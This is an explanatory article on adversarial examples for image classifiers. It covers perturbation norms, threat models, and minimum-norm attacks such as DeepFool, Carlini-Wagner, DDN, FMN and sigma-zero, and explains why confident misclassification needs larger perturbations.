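# Minimal adversarial perturbations and confident misclassification: what attacks optimise and what they leave out

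## Adversarial examples and the terms used to describe them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Most research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. The attacker changes the picture, usually very slightly, so that the classifier returns the wrong label. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this an evasion attack and traces it to 1988 and to work on spam filters in 2004. Interest grew quickly after 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep neural networks, and researchers have since built adversarial examples for speech, video, text and malware detection.

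The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted every pixel value in the photograph by 0.007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The network GoogLeNet labelled the original correctly but labelled the altered version a gibbon, although a person sees no difference between the two. The perturbation is the altered input minus the original.

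### From pixels to a label

To a classifier, a picture is a list of numbers. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use one number per pixel for a greyscale picture and three for a colour one, each between 0 and 1, so a colour picture 224 pixels square comes to 150,528 numbers. The layers of the network turn that list into one raw score per class, the logit. A last step, the softmax function, converts the logits $Z_i$ into probabilities:

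$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j(x)}}$$

The softmax probabilities add up to 1. The label is the class with the highest probability, and that probability is the model's confidence. Despite the name, nothing in softmax ensures that a model with 84% confidence is right 84% of the time.

Suppose a network with three classes gives the panda photograph logits of 4 for panda, 2 for gibbon and 1 for koala. Softmax turns these into about 84%, 11% and 4%. The margin of a class is its logit minus the highest logit among the others, so panda has a margin of 2. If an attacker alters the photograph so that the logits become 2.5, 3 and 1, panda's margin drops to −0.5 and the network labels the photograph gibbon with 57% confidence. A different alteration might give logits of 1, 6 and 1, which also produce the label gibbon, but with 99% confidence. A score based only on the label would rate these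 two alterations equally.

An input lies on the decision boundary, the surface separating inputs with different labels, when its top two logits are equal. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes an adversarial perturbation as a step that crosses this surface while staying inside a small ball around the original input. For a two-class linear classifier, which labels an input by the sign of $w^\top x + b$, the straight-line distance to the boundary is $|w^\top x + b| / \lVert w \rVert_2$. This is the margin divided by the length of the weight vector, so the margin determines the distance. In a deep network, the margin doesn't directly determine the distance, because the margin is a difference in logits, the distance is a difference in pixel values, and the ratio between them varies across the input space.

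Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such a short step can be enough. If each of $n$ inputs shifts by $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight, and the weights have average magnitude $m$, the score moves by $\epsilon m n$. The change in the score therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though each input moves by only $\epsilon$. With 150,528 inputs and an $\epsilon$ of 0.007, the score moves by about 1,050 times the average weight magnitude. Goodfellow and colleagues conjecture that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen, and how easily their attack works is decent evidence for this.

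### The explanation beside the label

Some systems show users an explanation along with a label. An explanation is anything the system offers to account for its output, such as a heatmap, a few similar examples or a written reason. The interpreter is the method that produces the explanation. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, write an explanation as a function $g(f, x)$ of the model $f$ and the input $x$, so changing the input alone can change the explanation too.

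The most common kind of explanation is the attribution map, which scores each input feature by its importance to the prediction. The scores can be laid over the panda photograph as a heatmap, where a user would hope to see high scores on the panda rather than on the bamboo behind it.

A gradient map is the simplest attribution map. The interpreter computes $\nabla_x f(x)$, the rate at which the class score changes with each pixel, and displays pixels with large values as bright. Many attacks start from a similar quantity, the gradient of the model's error with respect to the pixels.

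Class activation maps work further inside the network, at a late layer containing a set of coarse grids that each show where a learned pattern occurs in the picture. The method weights each grid by its contribution to the chosen class, adds the weighted grids together and stretches the result over the picture. This produces a soft blob rather than the speckle of a gradient map. Grad-CAM, a widely used version, calculates the weights from gradients.

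A counterfactual explanation is meant to inform its reader. It describes a changed input that would have received a different output, as when a lender tells an applicant that the loan would have been approved with a somewhat higher income. An adversarial example is also an input changed until the prediction changes. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (Balli, Stendardo and colleagues, 2026) describes the two as closely related, with different objectives and constraints.

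Someone who can alter the input can try to control four things: the size of the perturbation, the label, the confidence and the explanation. The standard attacks address the first three. Baniecki and Biecek survey work on the fourth, including attacks that change the explanation heatmap without changing the label.

### How to measure a perturbation

Researchers measure the size of a perturbation with a norm. Carlini and Wagner give the general formula for a perturbation $v$ with $n$ entries:

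$$\lVert v \rVert_p = \left( \sum_{i=1}^{n} |v_i|^p \right)^{1/p}$$

Setting $p$ to 1 gives L1, the sum of the absolute changes, and setting it to 2 gives L2, the straight-line distance. As $p$ grows without limit, the largest entry dominates the sum, and the result is L-infinity, the largest absolute change. L0 counts the features that changed and is only loosely a norm.

The choice matters when comparing two perturbations of a greyscale picture 224 pixels square, one that shifts every pixel by a single brightness level out of 255 and another that flips one pixel from black to white.

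| Norm | Every pixel shifted by 1/255 | One pixel flipped |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 50,176 | 1 |
| L1 | 197 | 1 |
| L2 | 0.88 | 1 |
| L-infinity | 0.004 | 1 |

The first perturbation is far larger than the second under the L0 and L1 norms, slightly smaller under L2, and tiny under L-infinity. "The smallest perturbation" is therefore defined only for a given norm.

A small norm also doesn't guarantee that the picture still shows the same thing. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. He compared the closest pairs of digits from different classes with a 4 under random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel, which still looks like a 4. The closest pair by L2, a real 4 and a real 9, are 2.83 apart, while the noisy 4 is 4.8 from its clean original. A different digit is therefore nearer under L2 than a noisy copy of the same one, and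 the same is true under L0 and L1. Under L-infinity the noisy copy is nearer, at 0.3, while any two digits of different classes are at least 0.76 apart. He left out the 1s, many of which look like 7s. This is one dataset of nearly black-and-white pictures, and Goodfellow restricts the case for L-infinity mostly to visual recognition. Carlini and Wagner decline to say which norm is best.

### Threat models

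A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can change, and what counts as success. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) insist on one because, unless what the attacker may do is defined, either no experiment can refute a claim of robustness or any experiment can.

**Goal.** An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class, while a targeted attack aims at one chosen class. A burglar who wants to get past a face-recognition door needs a targeted attack, because the system has to classify him as someone with access. An attacker spreading malware benefits only when a malicious file is classified as harmless. An untargeted attack can succeed without doing much harm. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) points out that ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, has separate classes for Siberian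 huskies and Alaskan malamutes, and an attack that swaps the two does little harm.

In the white-box setting, the attacker has full access to the model, including its architecture and parameters, and can compute gradients directly. In the black-box setting, the attacker can at most send inputs and observe the outputs, which may be probabilities or only labels. NIST calls everything in between grey-box. Limiting attackers to black-box access gives less protection than it might seem to, because they can train a substitute model, attack it, and try the results on the real target. Carlini and colleagues recommend that defenders assume white-box access, following the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works.

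The **permitted change** is usually defined by a norm and a limit on it, but it needn't be. A malware author can rewrite any amount of the file as long as the program still works as malware.

**Success test.** Carlini and colleagues describe two tests in common use. A fixed-budget attack looks for the worst error among perturbations no larger than a set size $\epsilon$:

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_p \le \epsilon} L(f(x+\delta), y)$$

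Here $\delta$ is the perturbation, $y$ the correct label, and $L$ a loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label:

$$\min_{\delta} \lVert \delta \rVert_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)$$

The two tests are connected because an input stays correctly classified under every perturbation within a given budget exactly when its smallest successful perturbation is larger than that budget. Knowing this minimum for every input would therefore give the whole robustness-perturbation curve, which plots the share of inputs still classified correctly against the allowed perturbation size.

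Both versions are in current use. Balli and colleagues, who studied a network that scores how visible an insert is in CT scans of a plastic test object, use the second form above, defining an adversarial example by the "minimal perturbation" that makes the prediction wrong. They add that the exact minimum is hard to find in a deep network, so people often use a fixed bound instead. *SDM* (2026), which proposes an attack for testing robustness, starts from the bound and accepts any perturbation within $\epsilon$ that produces a wrong label.

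### Whether the change has to be imperceptible

Neither formula refers to human perception, but many definitions do. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) gives a common definition of an adversarial example as a sample that changes the prediction under an "imperceptible perturbation". Balli and colleagues also describe the perturbations as imperceptible in their introduction, but their formal definition treats this only as a further requirement in many applications. The requirement, as they write it, is weaker than imperceptibility. It is only that a person's judgement of the scan stay the same, so visible noise could meet it.

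Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, state that adversarial examples need not be imperceptible and call the opposite view a common misunderstanding. They argue that if the definition required imperceptibility, adversarial examples for humans would be impossible, because nobody can be fooled by a change they cannot perceive. They then made adversarial examples for humans by building perturbations against ten vision models at once, with a maximum change of 32 brightness levels out of 255. People could see the perturbations, but a cat still looked like a cat to anyone with time to study it. When 38 volunteers saw the pictures for about 63 milliseconds each, the perturbations influenced which class they chose.

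Goodfellow, who says he coined the term "adversarial example", also favours a broader definition. He writes that the 2013 paper used the term for small or imperceptible changes, but that usage has since changed and there is no standard definition. He now prefers to define it as any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, and he includes his own unperturbed phone picture of an apple in a mesh bag.

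That is probably too broad for work that measures perturbations, but he explains well why researchers began to require small ones. To call an output wrong, a researcher has to know the right answer for the altered picture, and asking people to label every picture is slow and expensive. If the change is small enough to preserve the class, the original label still applies. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* lists three definitions of error: the altered input gets a different prediction from the original, a prediction that is wrong for the altered input, or a prediction that differs from the original's true class. If the model classified the original correctly, all three agree as long as the true class doesn't change. If the perturbation turns a 4 into a 9, they disagree, and a perfect classifier would "fail" by the first and third. By this reasoning, the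 limit on perturbations should be as large as possible without changing the class, whether or not anyone notices the change.

The other argument for imperceptibility is about security: an attacker has to go unnoticed. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, doubt that this often holds. They sort attackers by what they may submit:

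- a given input with changes no human can detect
- a given input with any change that preserves its content
- any input that looks genuine
- any input that carries the required content or function
- anything at all

Someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter falls under the second heading. He can crop the picture or film a television screen, and his viewers won't mind. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) similarly distinguishes changes nobody can see from the wider set of images that a classifier and a human label differently. This wider set includes images with conspicuous stickers that don't change the true class.

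NIST's account contains little field evidence, but what there is favours Gilmer and colleagues. Researchers went through 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked and blurred images without using optimisation. This is weak evidence for a general claim because it covers only one detector and only the cases that detector was unsure of, but it fits the boxing match example better than the panda example.

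Research practice has also moved away from imperceptibility. As early as 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked MNIST digits by shifting each pixel by 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white, reasoning that people can still read the result easily. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) argues that the field's whole motivation rests on imperceptibility, notes that conventional perturbation budgets now go well beyond it, and uses only small ones. By Goodfellow's reasoning, a visible perturbation is acceptable as long as the image keeps its class.

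## How attacks search for the smallest perturbation

In practice the minimum-norm problem has a second condition, the box constraint: every pixel value must stay between 0 and 1, so that the result is still a valid picture. Pintor, Roli and colleagues, in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, include it and express the changed label through the margin:

$$\min_{\delta} \lVert \delta \rVert_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad z(x+\delta) < 0 \quad \text{and} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

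Here $d$ is the number of pixel values and $z$ is the margin of the correct class, which is negative exactly when the classifier misclassifies the picture. For a targeted attack, the chosen wrong class must have a positive margin instead.

### Why every attack returns an upper bound

For a linear classifier the problem has an exact solution. The decision boundary is flat, so the shortest L2 route to it runs at right angles to it, and Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give the perturbation as

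$$\delta = -\frac{z(x)}{\lVert w \rVert_2^2}\, w$$

where $w$ holds the weights. The boundary of a deep network curves, and no formula gives its position. An attacker can compute the logits and their gradient at one point, move, and compute them again. The region of wrong labels may also bulge towards the input in several places, so a step-by-step search can settle on one bulge while another lies closer in a different direction. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, called the exact calculation a hard problem in general and settled for an approximation.

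An attack that finds a working perturbation of size 0.5 shows that the minimum is 0.5 or less, but not how much less. Carlini and Wagner contrast this upper bound with a proven lower bound, which is much harder to get. A weak attack can only overestimate the minimum, which makes a network look more robust than it is. Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024), in *HO-FMN*, compare a failed attack to a search for software bugs that finds none, since there may still be bugs.

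### A toy classifier with two features

As an example, suppose the margin of the correct class is $z = 3a + 4b - 5$ and the input is $a = 1$, $b = 1$. Then $z = 2$, so the label is correct. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to lower $3a + 4b$ by 2, and the smallest change to the input that does this depends on the norm.

| Norm to minimise | Change to a | Change to b | L1 size | L2 size | L-infinity size |
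|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| L2 | −0.24 | −0.32 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| L-infinity | −0.286 | −0.286 | 0.571 | 0.404 | 0.286 |

All three perturbations land exactly on the boundary, and a hair more changes the label.

Under L1, a unit of change adds the same amount to the norm on either feature, so the attacker changes only $b$, which has the larger weight. Under L-infinity, only the largest change counts, so the attacker can move $a$ as far as $b$ without increasing the norm, and the best attack moves both equally. L2 squares the changes, so one large change adds more to the norm than two moderate ones with the same total, and the best changes to $a$ and $b$ are in proportion to their weights, 3 to 4.

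The L1, L2 and L-infinity distances are the margin of 2 divided by a measure of the weights called the dual norm. For L1 the dual norm is the largest weight, 4, which gives 0.50. For L2 it is the straight-line length of the weights, 5, which gives 0.40, and for L-infinity it is their sum, 7, which gives 0.286. L0 instead counts changed features. Its minimum is one, and lowering $b$ by 0.50 or $a$ by 0.667 achieves it equally well.

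The shapes of the perturbations differ much more in a real image. An L-infinity attack tends to change nearly every pixel slightly, while an L1 attack concentrates its changes on the few pixels with the steepest gradients. The box constraint limits this concentration because no pixel value can change by more than 1, so any remaining change has to go to the pixels with the next steepest gradients.

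### Penalties and linear approximations

Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem for deep networks as a targeted attack under L2. They replaced the requirement of a changed label with a penalty and minimised

$$c\,\lVert \delta \rVert + \text{loss}(x+\delta, t)$$

The loss is high when the network gives the target class $t$ a low probability, and the constant $c$ sets how heavily the objective penalises the size of the perturbation. If $c$ is too high, the perturbation stays too small to change the label. If $c$ is too low, the label changes but the perturbation is larger than necessary. The attack therefore runs L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that can respect the box constraint, with several values of $c$ and keeps the smallest perturbation that succeeds. This would find the smallest possible perturbation if the loss were convex, with a single valley, but a deep network's loss has many valleys,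 so the search may return a larger one.

The perturbations were still small. Szegedy and colleagues measured them by the root-mean-square change per pixel, which averaged 0.058 (an L2 distance of about 1.6) for an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units. These perturbations reduced the network's accuracy to zero. Random noise of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on only 5% of the digits. The direction of a perturbation therefore matters far more than its size, and an attack's main task is to find the right direction.

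L-BFGS was slow, however. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested it on a laptop, it took more than 50 seconds for each image from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their own method, DeepFool, took 1.1 seconds on the same network and found slightly smaller perturbations, averaging 2.3% of the image's L2 norm, compared with 2.4% for L-BFGS.

DeepFool drops the penalty and its constant. It treats the network as linear around the current point, uses the formula for flat boundaries to compute the smallest step to the boundary, takes that step, and repeats until the label changes. With more than two classes, it estimates the distance to each rival class's boundary and moves toward the nearest. Because the steps can end exactly on the boundary, the attack finally enlarges the total perturbation by 2% to cross it. For other norms, it uses the gradient's dual norm instead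 of its Euclidean length.

A curved version of the toy classifier shows why repeating the step helps. Let $z = 3a^2 + 4b^2 - 5$, which is again 2 at the input (1, 1). The gradient there is (6, 8), with length 10, so the first estimate of the distance is 0.20. Moving that far leads to (0.88, 0.84), where $z$ is still about 0.15 and the label hasn't changed. A second step brings the total distance to 0.217, which matches the true minimum to three decimal places.

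In a deep network, DeepFool may not find the smallest perturbation. Each step heads for the boundary nearest to the current point, which may not be the one nearest to the original picture, and the search ends at the first crossing. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the method greedy and say it is "not guaranteed to converge to the optimal perturbation". In their tests on GoogLeNet with ImageNet pictures, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the picture's norm, against 4.7% for the one-step sign attack that Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda. The comparison disadvantages the sign attack, which is designed for the L-infinity norm and here used a single step size for the whole test set. Even so, taking 4.7% as the network's robustness would overestimate it by a factor of about 25.

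Carlini and Wagner returned to the penalty in 2016 and rebuilt its parts. Their L2 attack minimises

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot \max\!\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x+\delta) - Z_t(x+\delta),\ 0\right)$$

The second term measures how far the target class's logit is below the highest logit. When the confidence parameter is zero, this term falls to zero once the target's logit equals the highest of the others, and the attack then minimises only the size of the perturbation. A higher confidence setting keeps the term active until the target's logit exceeds the others by a chosen margin.

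Using logits rather than probabilities in the loss makes a large difference to the search. Carlini and Wagner checked 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that the target's logit rises roughly linearly along a straight line from an image to its adversarial example. The probability therefore follows an S-curve that starts out almost flat. In a two-class softmax, a logit margin of 10 gives a confidence of 99.995%, and the probability changes about 5,500 times more slowly there than at the boundary. A loss built on probabilities therefore needs a very large $c$ to get the search moving. Once the search leaves the flat part, that same $c$ makes the loss far outweigh the size term, so the optimiser moves quickly towards the target class without keeping the perturbation small.

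Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses on MNIST with randomly chosen target classes. Cross-entropy, which is the usual training loss and which Szegedy and colleagues had used, produced perturbations about 25% larger than the logit loss did. The logit loss succeeded on every image, compared with 44% for a loss based on the gap between probabilities.

The attack still has to find $c$. In the toy case, the two terms balance at a distance of 0.25 when $c$ is 0.1, short of the boundary at 0.40, and the attack doesn't reach the boundary until $c$ is 0.16. The right value depends on how far away the boundary is and how steeply the logits change, so every picture needs its own search. To compare losses, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of $c$ per picture, with 10,000 optimisation steps for each value.

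They handled the box constraint with a change of variables. Each pixel of the altered picture becomes $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh(w_i)+1)$, which lies between 0 and 1 for any $w_i$, so the optimiser can change $w_i freely$. They also rounded each pixel to one of the 256 brightness levels an image file can store. Most earlier work had skipped the rounding, which did no harm when perturbations were large, but these perturbations were small enough for rounding to undo the attack.

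Gradient descent works poorly on the L-infinity norm because the norm measures only the largest change. It shrinks the change to one pixel while the change to another grows past it, then swaps them, and makes no progress. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every change above a threshold and lowered the threshold by a tenth each time all the changes fitted under it. For L0, they ran the L2 attack repeatedly and after each run froze the pixel that contributed least, until the attack failed.

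On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's L2 perturbations averaged 0.17, against 0.85 for DeepFool, which they had reimplemented themselves. On ImageNet, using the Inception v3 network, the figures were 0.32 and 0.91. The ImageNet comparison is cleaner because the network had classified all 1,000 pictures correctly before the attack. The CIFAR-10 network was wrong on about a fifth of its test pictures, and a picture that is already misclassified needs no perturbation.

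Their best-known result concerns defensive distillation, a training method that had reportedly cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Distillation made the logits roughly 100 times larger. This pushed the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the computer rounded the gradient to zero, and L-BFGS and DeepFool could not move from the original image. The attack on logits succeeded on every image. Distillation did raise the average L2 perturbation needed on CIFAR-10 from 0.17 to 0.36, but both distances are tiny, and the protection was much weaker than the failed attacks had suggested.

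### Adjusting a size limit instead of a penalty

The search over $c$ made the Carlini and Wagner attack slow. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found that the best $c$ on MNIST ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$ across images, a factor of about 65,000. The Carlini and Wagner attack took over 35 hours on 1,000 ImageNet images, while their alternative, DDN, took less than 10 minutes and, by their account, gave better results on untargeted attacks.

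DDN starts from the fact that the fixed-budget problem is easier. If a perturbation outgrows its budget, the attack can simply scale it back, whereas no such simple operation moves a point into the region of wrong labels. DDN therefore always works with a definite size limit $\epsilon$ and adjusts it as it goes:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss, scale it to a fixed length, and add it to the perturbation.
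2. If the current picture already fools the network, multiply $\epsilon$ by $1-\gamma$. If it doesn't, multiply $\epsilon$ by $1+\gamma$.
3. Rescale the perturbation to length $\epsilon$ and clip the pixels to the valid range.

After a set number of rounds, the attack returns the smallest perturbation that worked. In the toy case with $\gamma$ at 5% and a starting limit of 1, the length falls to about 0.40 in about twenty rounds and then swings back and forth across the boundary. Each swing down and up multiplies the limit by $1-\gamma^2$, which is slightly less than 1, so later swings reach slightly smaller lengths and refine the answer. DDN can also use cross-entropy without the trouble that Carlini and Wagner had with it, because the scaling in step 1 removes the huge differences in gradient size and step 2 uses only the label.

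FMN, which Pintor and colleagues presented in 2021, extended the idea beyond L2. DDN rescales every perturbation to exactly the size limit, which they argue hampers the search under other norms, particularly those that favour few changes. FMN shrinks a perturbation only when it exceeds the limit. It also uses the logit margin as its loss and gradually reduces the adjustments to $\epsilon$ so that $\epsilon$ oscillates less.

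FMN needs no starting value for $\epsilon$ either. Until it finds an adversarial example, it sets $\epsilon$ to the perturbation's current size plus the ratio of the margin to the gradient's dual norm. On the toy classifier, the first estimates are exact for all three norms: 0.50, 0.40 and 0.286. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Pintor and colleagues report faster convergence than rival minimum-norm attacks under L0, L1 and L-infinity, and results comparable to the best under L2.

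DDN and FMN both work like fixed-budget attacks, except that they adjust the budget as they run. At every step they search for the most confident error within the current budget, and they use the outcome only to decide whether to shrink or grow the budget.

The settings of such an attack can noticeably change how robust a network appears. Mura and colleagues split FMN into interchangeable parts: the loss, the optimiser, and the rule for reducing the step size. They then tuned 12 combinations separately for each of 12 defended networks, using the L-infinity norm. For every network, the best tuned attack gave a measured accuracy 1.9 to 3.9 percentage points lower than the original settings did. Testing with the original settings had therefore overstated the networks' robustness by at least that much.

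A loss called DLR was usually the best on CIFAR-10. It divides the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so multiplying all the logits by 100, as distillation roughly did, leaves it unchanged. With tuned settings, the median smallest perturbation for the nine defended CIFAR-10 networks was between 11 and 13 brightness levels out of 255. For the undefended CIFAR-10 network in Carlini and Wagner's tests, the mean was a little over 2. Defences clearly help, though these are different networks and the comparison is between a median and a mean.

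### Few large changes or many small ones

L0 remained the hardest norm to minimise. Finding the true minimum is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. Gradients don't help directly either, because the number of changed values stays the same when an already changed value moves a little further.

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with a smooth stand-in:

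$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + s}, \qquad s = 0.001$$

A change of 0.5 contributes 0.996 to this sum, a change of 0.1 contributes 0.91, and a change of 0.01 only 0.09. In the toy case, the L1 solution scores about 1 and the L2 solution about 2. These scores are close to the true counts, but unlike those counts, the sum has a gradient that an optimiser can follow. The sum can stay low even when many tiny changes remain, each of which would count as a full change under L0, so the attack sets every change below a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold while the picture fools the network and lowers it when it doesn't, much as DDN adjusts its size limit. The attack needs no search over a penalty constant, because the misclassification term drops to zero once the label is wrong.

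In one test, Cinà and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist L2 and L-infinity attacks. The median sigma-zero perturbation changed 11 of the picture's 3,072 values, against 26 for FMN. BB came closest to sigma-zero, changing 16 values but taking about six times as long. It starts from a picture that already has another label and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. On a network trained against L1 attacks, the two attacks were nearly level, at 32 and 34 values, and differed mainly in speed. These counts treat the red, green and blue values of a pixel separately, whereas Carlini and Wagner counted whole pixels, so the two sets of L0 figures aren't comparable.

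L1 attacks also tend to concentrate their changes, as the toy case predicts. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in an October preprint, *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested whether the attacks need this concentration to succeed. They fixed the L1 budget and capped how far any single value could move. Their main experiment covered 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinary network, with FMN among the attacks. In every combination, the attack kept at least 95% of its original success under some cap of 32 brightness levels or fewer. At the caps they selected, the median attack kept 97% of its success while its largest single change fell by 80%.

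The toy classifier shows how this can happen. If every change is capped at 0.3, the L1 solution of lowering $b$ by 0.50 is no longer allowed. Lowering $b$ by 0.3 and $a$ by 0.267 still reaches the boundary, with a total change of 0.567. That is 13% larger than before but still within a budget of 0.6. Clipping the original change to 0.3 fails because it leaves $z$ at 0.8. Shirian and colleagues saw the same contrast on CIFAR-10 with a cap of 16 levels. FMN succeeded on about 92% of pictures when they enforced the cap throughout the attack, and on 4% when they clipped its finished perturbations.

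The study measured success within a budget, so it shows that well-spread perturbations exist within budgets commonly used for testing, not that the smallest L1 perturbation is spread out. The pattern also weakened on networks trained to resist attacks. Against two vision transformers trained to resist L-infinity attacks, the attack APGD met the 95% mark only with no cap.

Their data give a reason to be cautious about all of these searches. APGD fooled an ordinary vision transformer on 63.5% of ImageNet pictures with no cap on the perturbation, but on 78.75% with a cap of 32 levels. Every perturbation allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped attack must have missed many perturbations that would have fooled the model. Shirian and colleagues also attribute such reversals to the limits of the search.

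### The same minimum as an explanation

Solving the same problem can also produce a counterfactual explanation, like the lender's advice about a higher income. Suppose the lender uses the toy classifier, where $a$ is an applicant's debt and $b$ is missed payments, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and $z$ is the margin for refusing the loan. With the L1 norm, the explanation is that half as many missed payments would have been enough. With the L-infinity norm, it is that both debt and missed payments needed to be 29% lower. Both explanations are true, and the choice of norm alone determines which one the applicant gets.

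When the input has two named features, a person can at least use either answer. For a photograph, the L2 or L-infinity answer is a list of very small changes to thousands of pixel values. This is a correct counterfactual, but nobody can see the changes, name them or act on them.

Better optimisation doesn't make the changes more meaningful to people, and may make them less so. Carlini and Wagner started from a black picture and looked for the smallest change that would make an MNIST network classify it as each digit. An earlier, weaker L0 attack had produced shapes that a person could clearly recognise as a 0, 2, 3 or 5. Their stronger attacks produced smaller changes, and none of the digits were recognisable. The digit 1 needed no change, since the network already classified the black picture as a 1. This result comes from one network on one simple dataset, but it fits the toy case. The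 attack minimises a distance in pixel values, and that objective doesn't reward changes that mean something to a person.

Work on explanations has therefore changed the objective or the output. FIMAP (2021), short for Feature Importance by Minimal Adversarial Perturbation, trains a neural network to produce the perturbations and uses them as importance scores that also point towards the nearest counterfactual. This suits data with named features, as in the loan example. For images, *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (Elliott, Law and Russell, 2021) also penalises the shift that a perturbation causes in the network's internal layers. The resulting perturbations are still invisible, but they are concentrated on the objects in the picture rather than the background, so they can be magnified and used as a heatmap.

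## Why a confident error needs a larger perturbation

Papers often describe adversarial examples as small perturbations that cause confident errors. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) lists among the field's main questions how to find inputs that "fool a model with high confidence while requiring only a small perturbation". An attacker can achieve both if the perturbation only has to stay below some limit. The two goals conflict if it must be as small as possible, because the smallest perturbation takes the input only to the point where the network is undecided.

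The smallest perturbation that changes the label puts the image on the decision boundary, where the two leading classes tie. This is because logits change continuously with the pixels. If a perturbation leaves the wrong label clearly ahead, shrinking it slightly reduces that lead only slightly, so the label is still wrong and the original perturbation wasn't the smallest. At the boundary, neither leading class can have a probability above 50%, and with many classes both may be far lower, because some of the probability goes to the other classes.

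### What each extra logit costs

In the toy classifier, the correct label starts with a margin of 2 and the weights have an L2 length of 5, so the boundary is 0.40 away. With two classes, softmax depends only on the margin. If the wrong label has a margin of $m$, its confidence is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A wrong label with 90% confidence needs a margin of $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. The attacker has to remove the correct label's margin of 2 and then build one of 2.2 for the wrong label, a total change of 4.2. Moving one unit changes the margin by 5, so the distance is 0.84.

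| Confidence in the wrong label | Margin needed | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.84 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.32 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 1.78 |

These distances ignore the limits on feature values, which matter in the last two rows. The 99% error would need $b$ slightly below zero. Stopping $b$ at zero and lowering $a$ a little further gives the same confidence at almost the same distance. No input within the limits produces the 99.9% error, because the wrong label's margin is at most 5, when both features are zero, and that gives 99.3% confidence.

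For any two-class linear model whose correct label has a margin of $z$, the distance is

$$d = \frac{z + \ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{\lVert w \rVert_*}$$

where $\lVert w \rVert_*$ is the dual norm of the weights. The cost of confidence is added to the distance to the boundary and doesn't depend on it. Going from 99% to 99.9% costs about 2.3 logits, or 0.46 in the toy case, wherever the input started. The relative cost is therefore highest for inputs that are already near the boundary. The 99% error takes 3.3 times the minimum perturbation in the toy case, but 24 times the minimum if the correct label's margin starts at 0.2 instead of 2.

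Under L0, however, a more confident error does not always need a larger perturbation. Lowering $b$ by 0.50 reaches the boundary, and lowering it to zero gives the wrong label 88% confidence, but both perturbations change only one feature, so both have an L0 size of 1.

With more than two classes, the margin no longer determines the confidence. A margin of 4.6 gives 99% confidence when there is only one other class, but 9% when there are 999 other classes, all exactly 4.6 below the top one.

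### The price varies in a deep network

Under L1, L2 and L-infinity, a more confident error needs a larger perturbation in any network with continuous logits, provided the attacker finds the true minimum in both cases. On the straight line from the original picture to one with a wrong-label margin of 5, the margin must pass through 2 earlier, so a shorter perturbation is enough for a margin of 2. In a deep network, the extra perturbation needed per logit is not fixed, because the gradient takes the place of the weights in the formula and changes as the picture changes.

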